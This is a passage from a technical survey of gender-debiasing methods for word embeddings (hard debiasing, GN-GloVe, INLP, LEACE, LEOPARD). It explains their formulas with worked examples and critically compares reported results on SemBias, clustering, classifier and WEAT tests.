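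Zhao and colleagues object that hard debiasing removes gender information from neutral words even in fields where it is essential, such as medicine and social science. One study they cite examines how men and women differ in their use of prescription opioids. "Opioid" is gender-neutral by definition, but a researcher studying these differences would want to keep its gender associations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that the association between "computer programmer" and "he" could be a useful statistic in some applications, and that the original vectors might be suitable there. But they recommend that people "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased vectors as much as possible, because software could amplify stereotypes. They respond to the argument that vectors only reflect society, and that society is what needs to change, by saying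 that software should at least not make society's biases worse.

Their default is reasonable for a program that ranks job applicants, where a gender association has no legitimate use. It is harder to defend for medical text. *OSCaR* (2020) notes that projection also changes the association of "pregnant" with "female" and "mother", which could make it harder for a program to work out whom a sentence refers to. "Pregnant" is not among the 218 exempt words, so hard debiasing would neutralize it. If mother–father were one of the equalized pairs, "pregnant" would end up exactly as close to "father" as to "mother". Adding the word to the exempt list would prevent this, but someone has to notice each such word first.

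## Training vectors that keep gender in one coordinate

Zhao and colleagues released their 2018 word list with GN-GloVe, a method that trains new vectors from text and pushes gender into a single coordinate. Users can keep that coordinate for work such as studying opioid use, or delete it for tasks such as ranking job applicants. The method does very well on tests with words from the list, but there is much less evidence about how well it works on other words.

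### Two added terms

GN-GloVe divides the vector of each word w into a neutral part n(w) and a reserved coordinate r(w). With 300 numbers per word, n(w) has 299 and r(w) is the last one. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe sum, which fits all 300 numbers to the word counts. J_D drives male and female seed words apart in the reserved coordinate, and J_E keeps gender out of the neutral parts of gender-neutral words. Zhao and colleagues found in early trials that the results did not depend much on the two weights of 0.8.

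They tried two versions of J_D. The one behind their main results measures the distance between two sums, one over the male seed words m and one over the female seed words f:

J_D = −|Σ r(m) − Σ r(f)|

Because of the minus sign, training lowers J_D by moving the groups apart. The formula doesn't limit how far apart they can move, so training needs a limit. Zhao and colleagues kept every coordinate of the vectors between −1 and 1, saying only that this avoids numerical difficulty. The formula also doesn't determine which gender ends up at the positive end.

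The other version gives each group a target:

J_D = Σ (1 − r(m))² + Σ (−1 − r(f))²

This pulls male seed words towards 1 and female ones towards −1, and the pull weakens as a word gets close to its target.

J_E needs a gender direction, v, which is the average of n(m) − n(f) over a set of word pairs. The term then adds up the squared dot products of v with all the neutral words:

J_E = Σ (v · n(w))²

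The term is zero when n(w) is at right angles to v for every neutral word. Hard debiasing achieves this exactly by subtracting each neutral word's gender component. GN-GloVe trades this term off against the GloVe term, so a neutral word can keep some of its gender component.

### Why the direction changes only once per epoch

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Zhao and colleagues calculate v at the start of each epoch and treat it as a constant until the next one, to save computation. The saving is large because v depends on the seed words' own vectors. If training took this into account, every adjustment to n(waiter) would require the slope of J_E with respect to that vector:

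(2/P) Σ (v · n(w)) n(w)

P is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all the neutral words in a vocabulary of 322,636.

As a side effect, fixing v stops training from lowering J_E by shrinking v (pulling the neutral parts of "waiter" and "waitress" together) instead of moving "nurse". But v goes out of date during the epoch because the seed words keep moving.

### One neutral word and one seed pair

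Suppose each vector has two neutral numbers and one reserved number, written after a semicolon. "Waiter" is (0.5, 0.4; 0.2), "waitress" is (−0.3, 0.4; −0.1) and "nurse" is (−0.5, 0.6; −0.3). If "waiter" and "waitress" are the only pair, v is the difference between their neutral numbers, (0.8, 0).

The distance version of J_D is −|0.2 − (−0.1)| = −0.3. The target version is 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45. The dot product of v with the neutral part of "nurse" is −0.4, so J_E is 0.16. One training step of size 0.1, using only the two added terms and their weights, changes the numbers as follows:

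| Number | Start | After a step, distance version | After a step, target version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved coordinate of "waiter" | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Reserved coordinate of "waitress" | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| First coordinate of "nurse" | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Reserved coordinate of "nurse" | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

J_E falls from 0.16 to 0.13. The reserved coordinate of "nurse" does not change, because neither added term includes it. The GloVe term does include it, and because "nurse" often appears near female words, that coordinate can still encode the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues plot the reserved coordinate and show that "housekeeper" and "doctor" lean towards different genders. The vectors are therefore meant to be neutral only after this last coordinate is deleted.

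Deleting it does not necessarily make "waitress" genderless either. J_E covers only neutral words, so "waitress" can keep gender in its other 299 numbers.

### Where the word list comes in

| Part of the list | Where it enters | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female seed words | J_D | Pushes the wrong word to one end of the reserved coordinate |
| Word pairs | The direction v | Tilts v |
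| Neutral words | J_E | Weakens gender in the neutral part of a gendered word, or leaves a stereotype in a neutral one |

Because v is an average of differences, it does not depend on which male word is paired with which female word, and J_D does not use the pairing at all. But if the seed words include every word in the 222 pairs, J_D pushes "viagra" and "toque" (a hat, paired with "beard") to the female end of the reserved coordinate.

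GN-GloVe's formulas take the neutral words as given, from WordNet definitions, although Zhao and colleagues write that the method identifies them while it learns the vectors and so avoids the errors of a separate classifier. Sorting mistakes therefore still carry over into training. They probably do less damage than in hard debiasing, because the reserved coordinate can still hold the gender of a gendered word on the neutral list.

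### Projections and general quality

Zhao and colleagues trained GloVe and GN-GloVe on the 2017 English Wikipedia and measured how far occupation words project onto the he − she direction. The average projection was 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe (35% lower) and 0.019 after hard debiasing (76% lower).

Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, found that the published GN-GloVe vectors were more biased than the original GloVe vectors by one measure. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original GloVe vectors and averaged the absolute values of their dot products with he − she. The average was 0.0375 for GloVe, 0.0007 for hard debiasing and 0.0555 for GN-GloVe.

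The reserved coordinate may explain both results. Training pushes "he" and "she" apart in that coordinate, and other words keep their gender leanings there, so a projection that includes it counts gender that the method stored on purpose. Neither paper specifies whether its average includes the coordinate. When Zhao and colleagues plotted only the neutral parts against v, the occupations were closer to zero than in GloVe. But J_E minimizes this quantity, so the plot mainly confirms that training worked as designed.

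A single direction may also miss much of the gender in the vectors. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites research from 2020 for the claim that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) estimated how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours are close to it partly because of gender. On their scale from 0 to 1, GN-GloVe scored 0.142, slightly worse than GloVe's 0.115.

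On general quality, GN-GloVe lost about two points on analogies but gained on most tests of word similarity:

| Test | GloVe | GN-GloVe, distance version | GN-GloVe, target version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 70.8 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| MSR analogies | 45.8 | 43.7 | 43.6 |
| WS353 similarity | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| RG-65 similarity | 75.3 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| MTurk-287 similarity | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
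| MTurk-771 similarity | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Rare-word similarity | 37.3 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| MEN similarity | 72.2 | 74.5 | 74.4 |

GN-GloVe's gains in similarity may come from the limit of −1 to 1 rather than from how it handles gender. Zhao and colleagues mention this limit only for GN-GloVe, and such a limit can by itself change the quality of vectors. Training ordinary GloVe with the same limit would show whether it explains the gains.

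### SemBias

The four-pair test on which hard debiasing did no better than guessing, described earlier, is part of a larger test called SemBias. An item might offer waiter–waitress (definition), doctor–nurse (stereotype), dog–cat and cup–lid. The program picks the pair (a, b) with the highest value of

cos(a − b, he − she)

and should pick waiter–waitress. Combining 20 stereotyped pairs with 22 definitional pairs gives 440 items, including the 40 whose definitional pairs were not seed words.

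Zhao and colleagues report scores for all 440 items and for these 40. Subtracting one from the other gives the scores on the remaining 400, whose definitional pairs were seed words:

| Vectors | All 440 items | 400 items with seed pairs | 40 items with other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 100% | 75.0% |

GN-GloVe made no mistakes at all on the seed pairs. All ten of its errors were among the other 40 items.

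The perfect score is nearly automatic because "he" and "she" are also on the list of 222 pairs, so training pushes them apart in the same coordinate as "waiter" and "waitress". Suppose that he − she and waiter − waitress both have a value of 4 in the reserved coordinate, and that the rest of each difference has length 3 and points in an unrelated direction. Each difference then has length 5, and their cosine is 16/25, or 0.64. If doctor − nurse has a value of only 0.5 in the reserved coordinate and is otherwise similar, its cosine with he − she is 0.13. The definitional pair therefore has the higher cosine even if the stereotype is as strong as before.

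Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, found evidence of this effect in the real vectors. For each word in SemBias, they listed its dot products with all the other words, before and after debiasing, and measured how similar the two lists were. The words gendered by definition changed most, although the stereotyped words should have. They then measured projections onto he − she and found that GN-GloVe mostly amplified gender in the definitional words and did less to reduce it in the stereotyped ones.

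A high SemBias score is therefore poor evidence that a method has removed stereotypes. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) criticises the test for favouring methods that work directly on the difference between "he" and "she". The test uses only that pair, and Zhang and colleagues showed that bias scores can change a great deal with the choice of pair.

### What 40 items can show

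Zhao and colleagues conclude from the 75% score that GN-GloVe can generalize from its training pairs to other gendered words. Some generalization is reasonable to expect, because a word such as "heiress" shares many neighbours with female seed words. The GloVe term should therefore give it a similar value in the reserved coordinate even if it is not on any list.

But 40 items are weak evidence for it. GN-GloVe got 30 right and GloVe got 23. Even if the items were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at roughly 59% to 87% for GN-GloVe and 41% to 73% for GloVe. The items are far from independent, because they contain only two definitional pairs. Each pair has the same cosine with he − she in all 20 of its items, and only the competing pairs change. GN-GloVe's score of 75% could mean that it got all 20 items right for one pair and 10 for the other. Zhao and colleagues do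 not give separate scores for the two pairs.

The evidence about stereotypes is thinner still. On these items, GloVe chose the stereotyped pair 8 times and GN-GloVe 6 times.

Papers disagree about how well GN-GloVe generalizes. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, repeat the 75% figure and comment that it does not generalize well. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) states that it generalized effectively on OntoNotes and WinoBias, which test whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. The SemBias subset was the only direct test on unlisted pairs.

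The 40 items are more useful for exposing methods that depend heavily on their word lists. Yang and Feng use the gendered words from Zhao and colleagues to predict the vectors of all other words, then subtract the prediction as unwanted gender information. Their method scored 85.9% on the full test but got 4 of the 40 items right. It treats every word outside the list as neutral, so it probably removed the gender from the two unlisted pairs. When Yang and Feng ran hard debiasing, it got 13 of the 40 items right (32.5%) instead of the original 10, which gives some idea of how much the score can vary between runs.

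A better test would leave a few dozen pairs off the list, train the vectors again and score them only on those pairs. Repeating this with different pairs would show how much the result depends on which ones the researcher leaves out.

### Four word sets instead of one coordinate

Kaneko and Bollegala object to earlier methods for a different reason. They regard some gender associations, such as "beard" with men and "bikini" with women, as harmless and sometimes useful, for example in a system that recommends products. They therefore divide words into four sets (feminine, masculine, neutral and stereotyped) and remove gender only from the last two.

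Their method works on finished vectors, so it does not need the original text. A neural network called an encoder turns each old vector into a new one, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the old vector from the new one. Training minimizes

L = 0.0001 (L_f + L_m + L_g) + L_r

The four terms work as follows:

- **L_f** comes from a small network that scores how feminine each new vector is, from 0 to 1. The term is the squared error when feminine words should score 1 and all others 0.
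- **L_m** does the same for masculine words.
- **L_g** adds up the squared dot products of neutral and stereotyped words with a gender direction. As in GN-GloVe, the direction is an average over word pairs, and it stays fixed during each epoch.
- **L_r** is the squared error of the decoder's reconstruction, which keeps the rest of each word's meaning.

Kaneko and Bollegala took the feminine and masculine word sets and the SemBias test data from Zhao and colleagues. They count 223 words in each gendered set, as Yang and Feng do, while Kumar and colleagues count 222. The stereotyped set has 166 occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues. Only the neutral set is new. Two annotators independently chose words from the 3,000 most frequent in English and then verified them, which gave 1,031 words.

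The borrowed sets suit this method better in one respect, because a masculine set can include "beard". But if they match the copy on Hugging Face, the feminine set contains "viagra" and "toque", and the first network learns to score both as feminine.

On SemBias, the new method raised GloVe's score from 80.2% to 84.3%, and from 57.5% to 65% on the 40 items. Kaneko and Bollegala also trained the encoder and decoder with only the reconstruction term, which ignores gender. This raised the scores to 82.7% and 62.5%, so the three gender terms added one correct answer on the 40 items. Applying the full method to GN-GloVe's vectors gave the best scores, 98.4% and 82.5%. These vectors got three more of the 40 items right than the original GN-GloVe vectors did, and reconstruction alone accounted for one of those three.

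Kaneko and Bollegala's plots show stereotyped words losing some of their gender while gendered words keep theirs. Other researchers found much smaller changes. Kolling and colleagues report that almost every SemBias word had nearly the same relations to other words as in GloVe, and in Yang and Feng's test the average projection fell only from 0.0375 to 0.0366. One reason may be that Kaneko and Bollegala gave reconstruction 10,000 times the weight of each gender term, after finding that larger gender weights made the reconstructions worse.

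## What gender information remains after removal

Hard debiasing sets a neutral word's gender component to zero, but a program can often tell from the rest of the vector whether the word used to lean male or female. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a classifier that did this correctly for 89% of strongly gendered words after hard debiasing, and for 97% in GN-GloVe. Later methods remove more gender information, and some provably prevent linear classifiers from predicting gender. Doing the same for every kind of classifier is much harder, and the attempts so far also damage other information about a word's meaning.

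### The argument in three premises

Gonen and Goldberg's case against hard debiasing and GN-GloVe has three premises:

1. Both methods define a word's gender bias as its projection on the gender direction, and both are designed to reduce that number.
2. Reducing it leaves most similarities between neutral words almost unchanged.
3. Those similarities carry stereotypes, because words with the same stereotype tend to be close together.

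They conclude that the methods mostly hide gender bias instead of removing it.

Three words are enough to show the idea. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0, 0), with male words on the positive side:

| Word | Original vector | After removing gender and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| captain | (0.6, 0.48, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

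The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.96. The similarity between "nurse" and "captain" rises from −0.36 to 0, so they are still far apart. The first coordinate no longer contains any gender information, but the third is positive for the two female-leaning words and negative for the male-leaning one. A program trained on a few labelled examples could learn to use this difference.

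### The tests

To test real vectors, Gonen and Goldberg measured each word's original gender bias by its projection on he − she in vectors without debiasing. They excluded the words that each method treats as gendered, which left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They compared the hard-debiased word2vec vectors with the originals, and GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

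In their first test, they sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels. If gender didn't affect the grouping, about half the words would land in the cluster that matches their gender leaning.

In the second test, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. They then correlated this count with the word's own original projection, first for the general vocabulary and then for professions only. A high correlation means that words which used to lean male still have mostly male-leaning neighbours.

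The classifier test used the 5,000 most gendered words, half leaning male and half leaning female. A support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries was trained on 1,000 of them and then predicted the gender of the other 4,000.

| Test | Original word2vec | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
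| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests, using first names such as Amy and John instead of words like "she" and "he", which the debiasing methods already handle well. The tests compared family with career words, arts with mathematics, and arts with science. All three associations were still statistically significant after hard debiasing (p-values of 0, 0.00016 and 0.047) and in GN-GloVe (0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006). The paper reports no effect sizes and no results for the original vectors, so these p-values don't show how much the associations weakened.

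The table leaves little doubt that a lot of gender information survives, but hard debiasing did remove some of it. The classifier's error rate rose about sixfold, from 1.75% to 11.1%. For professions, the share of variation explained by the neighbours' gender fell from 56% to 37%. GN-GloVe changed much less on every test except clustering.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is somewhat unfair to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had already described gender associations between neutral words and called them indirect bias. They stated that reducing this bias was one of their goals, and pointed out that it would survive even if someone deleted every gendered word from the vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that the earlier paper treats indirect bias as a nuance, does not measure how widespread it is before and after debiasing, and offers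 no way to address it.

The objection is sound, because their measure β, the share of a similarity that comes from the gender direction, cannot detect the gender information that remains after removal. In the example of "nurse" and "receptionist", β is only 1.5%. After hard debiasing, β is zero for every pair of neutral words, because those words no longer have a component along the gender direction.

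Most neutral words have only a small gender component, so removing it can't move them far from their neighbours.

The clustering test is weaker in its choice of words. Its 1,000 words are the most gendered 4% of the vocabulary used for hard debiasing. The female list starts with "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the male list with "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". "Mums" is female by definition, so it should not count as a stereotype. Several of the male words come from sports reports, so a program that could only tell sport from family and clothing might still score well. High accuracy on these words does not mean that a program could guess the original leaning of "dentist" or "accountant". The neighbour test includes milder words, and its correlations also stayed high, which partly answers this objection.

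The third premise raises a harder problem, because related jobs share real meaning as well as stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but would belong together in any good embedding. The neighbour test can't distinguish shared meaning from shared stereotypes. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) points out that "chemist" may count as male-biased only because it is close to other scientific professions that originally leaned male. A vector for "chemist" that was far from "physicist" would pass the test but represent the word's meaning poorly. None of these studies estimates how high the correlation would be in vectors that were accurate about what each job involves but free of stereotypes, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.606 comes from stereotypes.

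The claim that the bias remains therefore assumes that recoverable gender is the same thing as bias. The tests establish only the narrower claim that a projection of zero on the gender direction does not make a word's vector gender-neutral. This matters for Gonen and Goldberg's main worry, a program that ranks résumés after learning from biased past decisions. Such a program could favour words from the male cluster without using that direction.

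If some gender associations are legitimate, a correction should not erase them all. *OSCaR* proposes a more targeted method. It identifies two groups of directions that should be unrelated, such as those for gender and occupations, and makes them perpendicular. It stretches other vectors gradually or leaves them alone. This is meant to break the link between gender and occupations without deleting gender from the vectors.

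### Double-Hard Debias

In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the gender information that remains after hard debiasing to word frequency. Common and rare words tend to occupy different regions of an embedding, even when their meanings have nothing to do with frequency. To test whether this affects the gender direction, the researchers trained GloVe vectors, added extra copies of sentences containing "boy" to the text and trained them again. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". They do not report how much these lengths change between two runs on the same text, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

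Their method removes one more direction before hard debiasing. To choose it, the method computes the principal components of the vectors and tries removing each in turn, then applies hard debiasing and clusters the 1,000 most gendered words, as in the test by Gonen and Goldberg. It keeps the version with the lowest clustering accuracy. The component removed was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

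Double-Hard Debias reduced clustering accuracy on those words to 55.5% for GloVe and 52.3% for word2vec, compared with 62.1% and 74.3% after ordinary hard debiasing. But the method chose which component to remove by minimizing this score, so a low score was expected. On WEAT, which was not used to choose the component, the method hardly improved on hard debiasing. The effect size for names with career and family words was 1.81 in the original GloVe vectors, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias. The method also does not check whether the chosen component is related to frequency. The component might represent a topic such as sport, and removing it would then stop k-means from splitting the words by that topic. The method gives no guarantee about what other programs could recover.

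Clustering scores also differ a lot between studies:

| Vectors | Gonen and Goldberg | Yang and Feng | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-debiased word2vec | 92.5% | – | 74.3% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | – | 80.5% | 62.1% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 85.6% | 100% |

All three studies clustered 500 words from each side. Small differences in the choice of words or the random starting points that k-means normally uses may explain the gaps. For GloVe, the 18-point gap between two studies of the same method is much larger than the 7 points that Double-Hard Debias gained.

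Gonen and Goldberg do not specify whether they deleted GN-GloVe's reserved gender coordinate before testing. When Wang and colleagues deleted the coordinate, the clusters still matched gender for 99.7% of the 1,000 words, so the other 299 coordinates contain plenty of gender information.

### Causal methods

Yang and Feng start from a causal picture of word vectors. In this picture, "mother" and "nurse" are like half-siblings: they share one parent, gender, but the rest of their meaning comes from different sources. Anything about "nurse" that gendered words can predict should therefore be gender. The method subtracts this prediction, which it makes by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights:

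V′ = V − D(DᵀD + αI)⁻¹DᵀV

The columns of D are the vectors of the gendered words from Zhao and colleagues' lists, the columns of V are the vectors of all other words, and I is the identity matrix. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and Yang and Feng set it to 60 because that value worked well in practice.

The causal picture assumes that gendered words mean little besides gender, which is not true of "bride" or "nun". Another problem is that the lists contain 446 words, while the vectors have only 300 dimensions. Without the penalty, so many words could almost certainly predict every other vector perfectly, and subtracting the prediction would leave nothing. The value of α therefore determines how much counts as gender, and the causal picture gives no way to choose it.

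The formula also has a consequence that limits what the method can hide. It can be rewritten as

V′ = α(DDᵀ + αI)⁻¹V

The matrix in front of V has an inverse whenever α is above zero, so the original vectors can be calculated exactly from the new ones and no information is lost. A linear classifier could undo the change by adjusting its weights. The method can still make gender harder to learn from a limited number of examples, because it shrinks the directions in which gendered words are strongest.

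Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, object to using whole gendered words as predictors. The vectors for "bride" and "bridegroom" both contain information about weddings, most of which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Ding and colleagues therefore represent gender by the differences within 11 hand-picked pairs, such as he–she and him–her. Each new vector is the sum of two parts. One is what remains of the old vector after linear regression removes everything that the 11 differences can predict. The other is an estimate of the word's vector from other ordinary words, minus the influence of the pairs from Zhao and colleagues' list, which serve as stand-ins for gender. A second version, which doesn't need those pairs, uses nouns and adjectives whose link to gender the researchers consider acceptable, although they admit that they select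 these words heuristically.

The two papers give these results on Gonen and Goldberg's tests, all for GloVe vectors:

| Method | Clustering accuracy | Correlation with neighbours' gender | The same, professions only | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.773 | 0.820 | 99.8% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 0.688 | 0.716 | 90.7% |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | 100% | 0.770 | 0.810 | 99.8% |
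| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 0.734 | 0.793 | 98.2% |
| Yang and Feng | 94.1% | 0.642 | 0.680 | 90.6% |
| Ding and colleagues, first version | 79.1% | 0.643 | 0.710 | 85.5% |
| Ding and colleagues, second version | 79.2% | 0.642 | 0.706 | 85.5% |

Yang and Feng's method clearly changed some neighbourhoods. Of the 100 words nearest to "nanny", fewer than 10 leaned male in the original vectors and about 60 did afterwards. For "warden" the number fell from about 90 to about 60. But k-means still separated the most gendered words better after their method than after hard debiasing. Ding and colleagues' method has the lowest classifier accuracy in the table, but the classifier still identified the gender of about six words in seven.

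Neither method guarantees that gender is unrecoverable. Both rely on causal diagrams that the researchers assumed, and both use only linear relationships. WEAT results vary as much as the clustering scores, so they don't show which method is better either. For names with career and family words in GN-GloVe, Ding and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 and Wang and colleagues 1.82.

### Removing one direction after another

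Ravfogel and colleagues use the he − she direction only to label words, and let a program find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict whether a word leans male, leans female or is neutral.
2. Subtract from every vector the directions that the classifier used, so that it can no longer tell the words apart.
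3. Train a new classifier on what is left.

Several rounds are necessary because a new classifier can often predict gender from other directions. In principle, the process stops when no linear classifier does better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 words of each kind.

In one of their comparisons, a linear classifier could still identify a word's gender 80.7% of the time after they removed the ten directions defined by Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, but only 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP. Ethayarajh and colleagues had proved that removing all the pair directions can make an embedding unbiased with respect to those pairs, but the 80.7% accuracy shows how much gender information remains in other words. The comparison favours INLP somewhat, since INLP trains on the same kind of labels that the test uses, but a gap of 26 points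 is large.

After all 35 rounds, the results depended on the test:

| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 49.3% |
| Small neural network | – | 85.0% |
| Overlap between k-means clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The overlap in the third row can range from 0% to 100%, so at 0.31% the clusters had almost nothing to do with gender. None of the three WEAT associations with names remained significant. But a neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender 85% of the time. A low clustering score is therefore poor evidence that gender information is gone. This weakens the case for Double-Hard Debias, which did not train a classifier on the debiased embeddings.

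Testing one nonlinear classifier doesn't show what others could recover. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried a support vector machine of the type that Gonen and Goldberg had used, and it did no better than chance on the same vectors. If they had tried only that classifier, the gender information would have seemed to be gone. They state that INLP does not protect against nonlinear classifiers and that users have to verify the results themselves.

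### One direction and a proof

Removing a single well-chosen direction is enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender, even though INLP's many rounds suggest that gender is spread over dozens of directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) averaged the vectors of the words in each group and removed the direction between the two averages. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on WEAT, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of bias.

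Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than giving every word the same answer if, and only if, the groups have the same average vector. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions. The theorem covers convex losses, whose graphs never curve downwards. Logistic regression and most other linear classifiers train with a loss of this kind.

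A linear classifier gives a word with vector x the score w · x + b, so a group's average score equals the score of its average vector. If male-leaning and female-leaning words have the same average vector, they also have the same average score. Under a convex loss, giving every word that average score produces a loss no higher than the classifier's, so the classifier can't beat a constant answer. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a classifier can get a lower logistic loss than any constant answer by setting w to a small multiple of the difference between them.

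Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move. For two groups, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

Here δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The formula applies only if Σ has an inverse. Without Σ⁻¹, this would be an ordinary projection like the one Haghighatkhah and colleagues used, applied after subtracting the overall average. Including Σ⁻¹ accounts for correlations between coordinates, so the method changes the vectors less.

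Both LEACE and hard debiasing subtract a multiple of one direction. Hard debiasing gets that direction from gendered pairs such as he–she, while LEACE can get it from the neutral words whose leanings it is supposed to hide. In the earlier example, after hard debiasing, the average of "nurse" and "receptionist" is (0, 0.7, 0.7) and "captain" is (0, 0.6, −0.8). The difference lies almost entirely along the third coordinate, which hard debiasing only rescaled. A longer or cleaner pair list would not necessarily fix this, because stereotyped words can differ in ways that "he" and "she" do not.

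LEACE also avoids much of INLP's damage to other information. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about 18 grammatical categories from the vectors of the language model BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by guessing. On BERT vectors of short biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to chance while changing the vectors only slightly.

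### Why blocking linear classifiers is not enough

Equal averages can hide a pattern that is obvious to a nonlinear program. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates after erasure, and the first one records whether a word belongs to medicine (1) or sport (−1):

| Kind of word | Vector | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Female-leaning, medicine | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Female-leaning, sport | (−1, −1) | 1 |
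| Male-leaning, medicine | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Male-leaning, sport | (−1, 1) | −1 |

If the four kinds are equally common, the words of each gender average to (0, 0), and logistic regression learns to assign each gender a 50% probability for every word. But the product of a word's coordinates reveals its gender, and a small neural network can learn an equivalent rule.

The example also shows a limit of the linear guarantee. Even though the averages are equal, a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four kinds correctly. The theorem still holds, because it is about expected loss, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar warning about tests that measure how well a linear score ranks one group above the other.

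The other limit is that gender can remain recoverable within subgroups. Among the medical words alone, the second coordinate separates the genders perfectly, so even a linear classifier could recover them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes between protecting a dataset as a whole and protecting each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues had seen the same problem with biographies, where gender might be hidden in the full collection but recoverable among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

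Protecting against nonlinear classifiers requires more than equal averages. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) try to make the whole distribution of male-leaning vectors match that of female-leaning ones. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. In the form they use, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The best version applies LEACE first and then looks for the remaining nonlinear differences.

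They tested it on about 22,000 words from GloVe, again labelled by their projection on a gender direction. Neural networks tried to recover each word's gender from the new vectors:

| Method | Gender recovered | Neighbourhood overlap | Correlation with human similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD alone | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
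| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods. The overlap score compares the half of the vocabulary nearest each word before and after removal, so unrelated vectors would score 0.50. The combined method came close to chance, at 50%, and preserved the most meaning. But it kept only 125 dimensions, whereas GloVe vectors usually have 300. Its overlap of 0.76 is roughly midway between 0.50 and 1.00, so it also lost about half of the neighbourhood structure that could be lost. Hard debiasing, by contrast, hardly changes similarity scores. The remaining gender information therefore seems closely tied to what the words mean.

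The 51.8% was measured with one type of neural network, and another type might do better. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear program without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data came about. They point out that, in the worst case, the information could be encrypted, and a method would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

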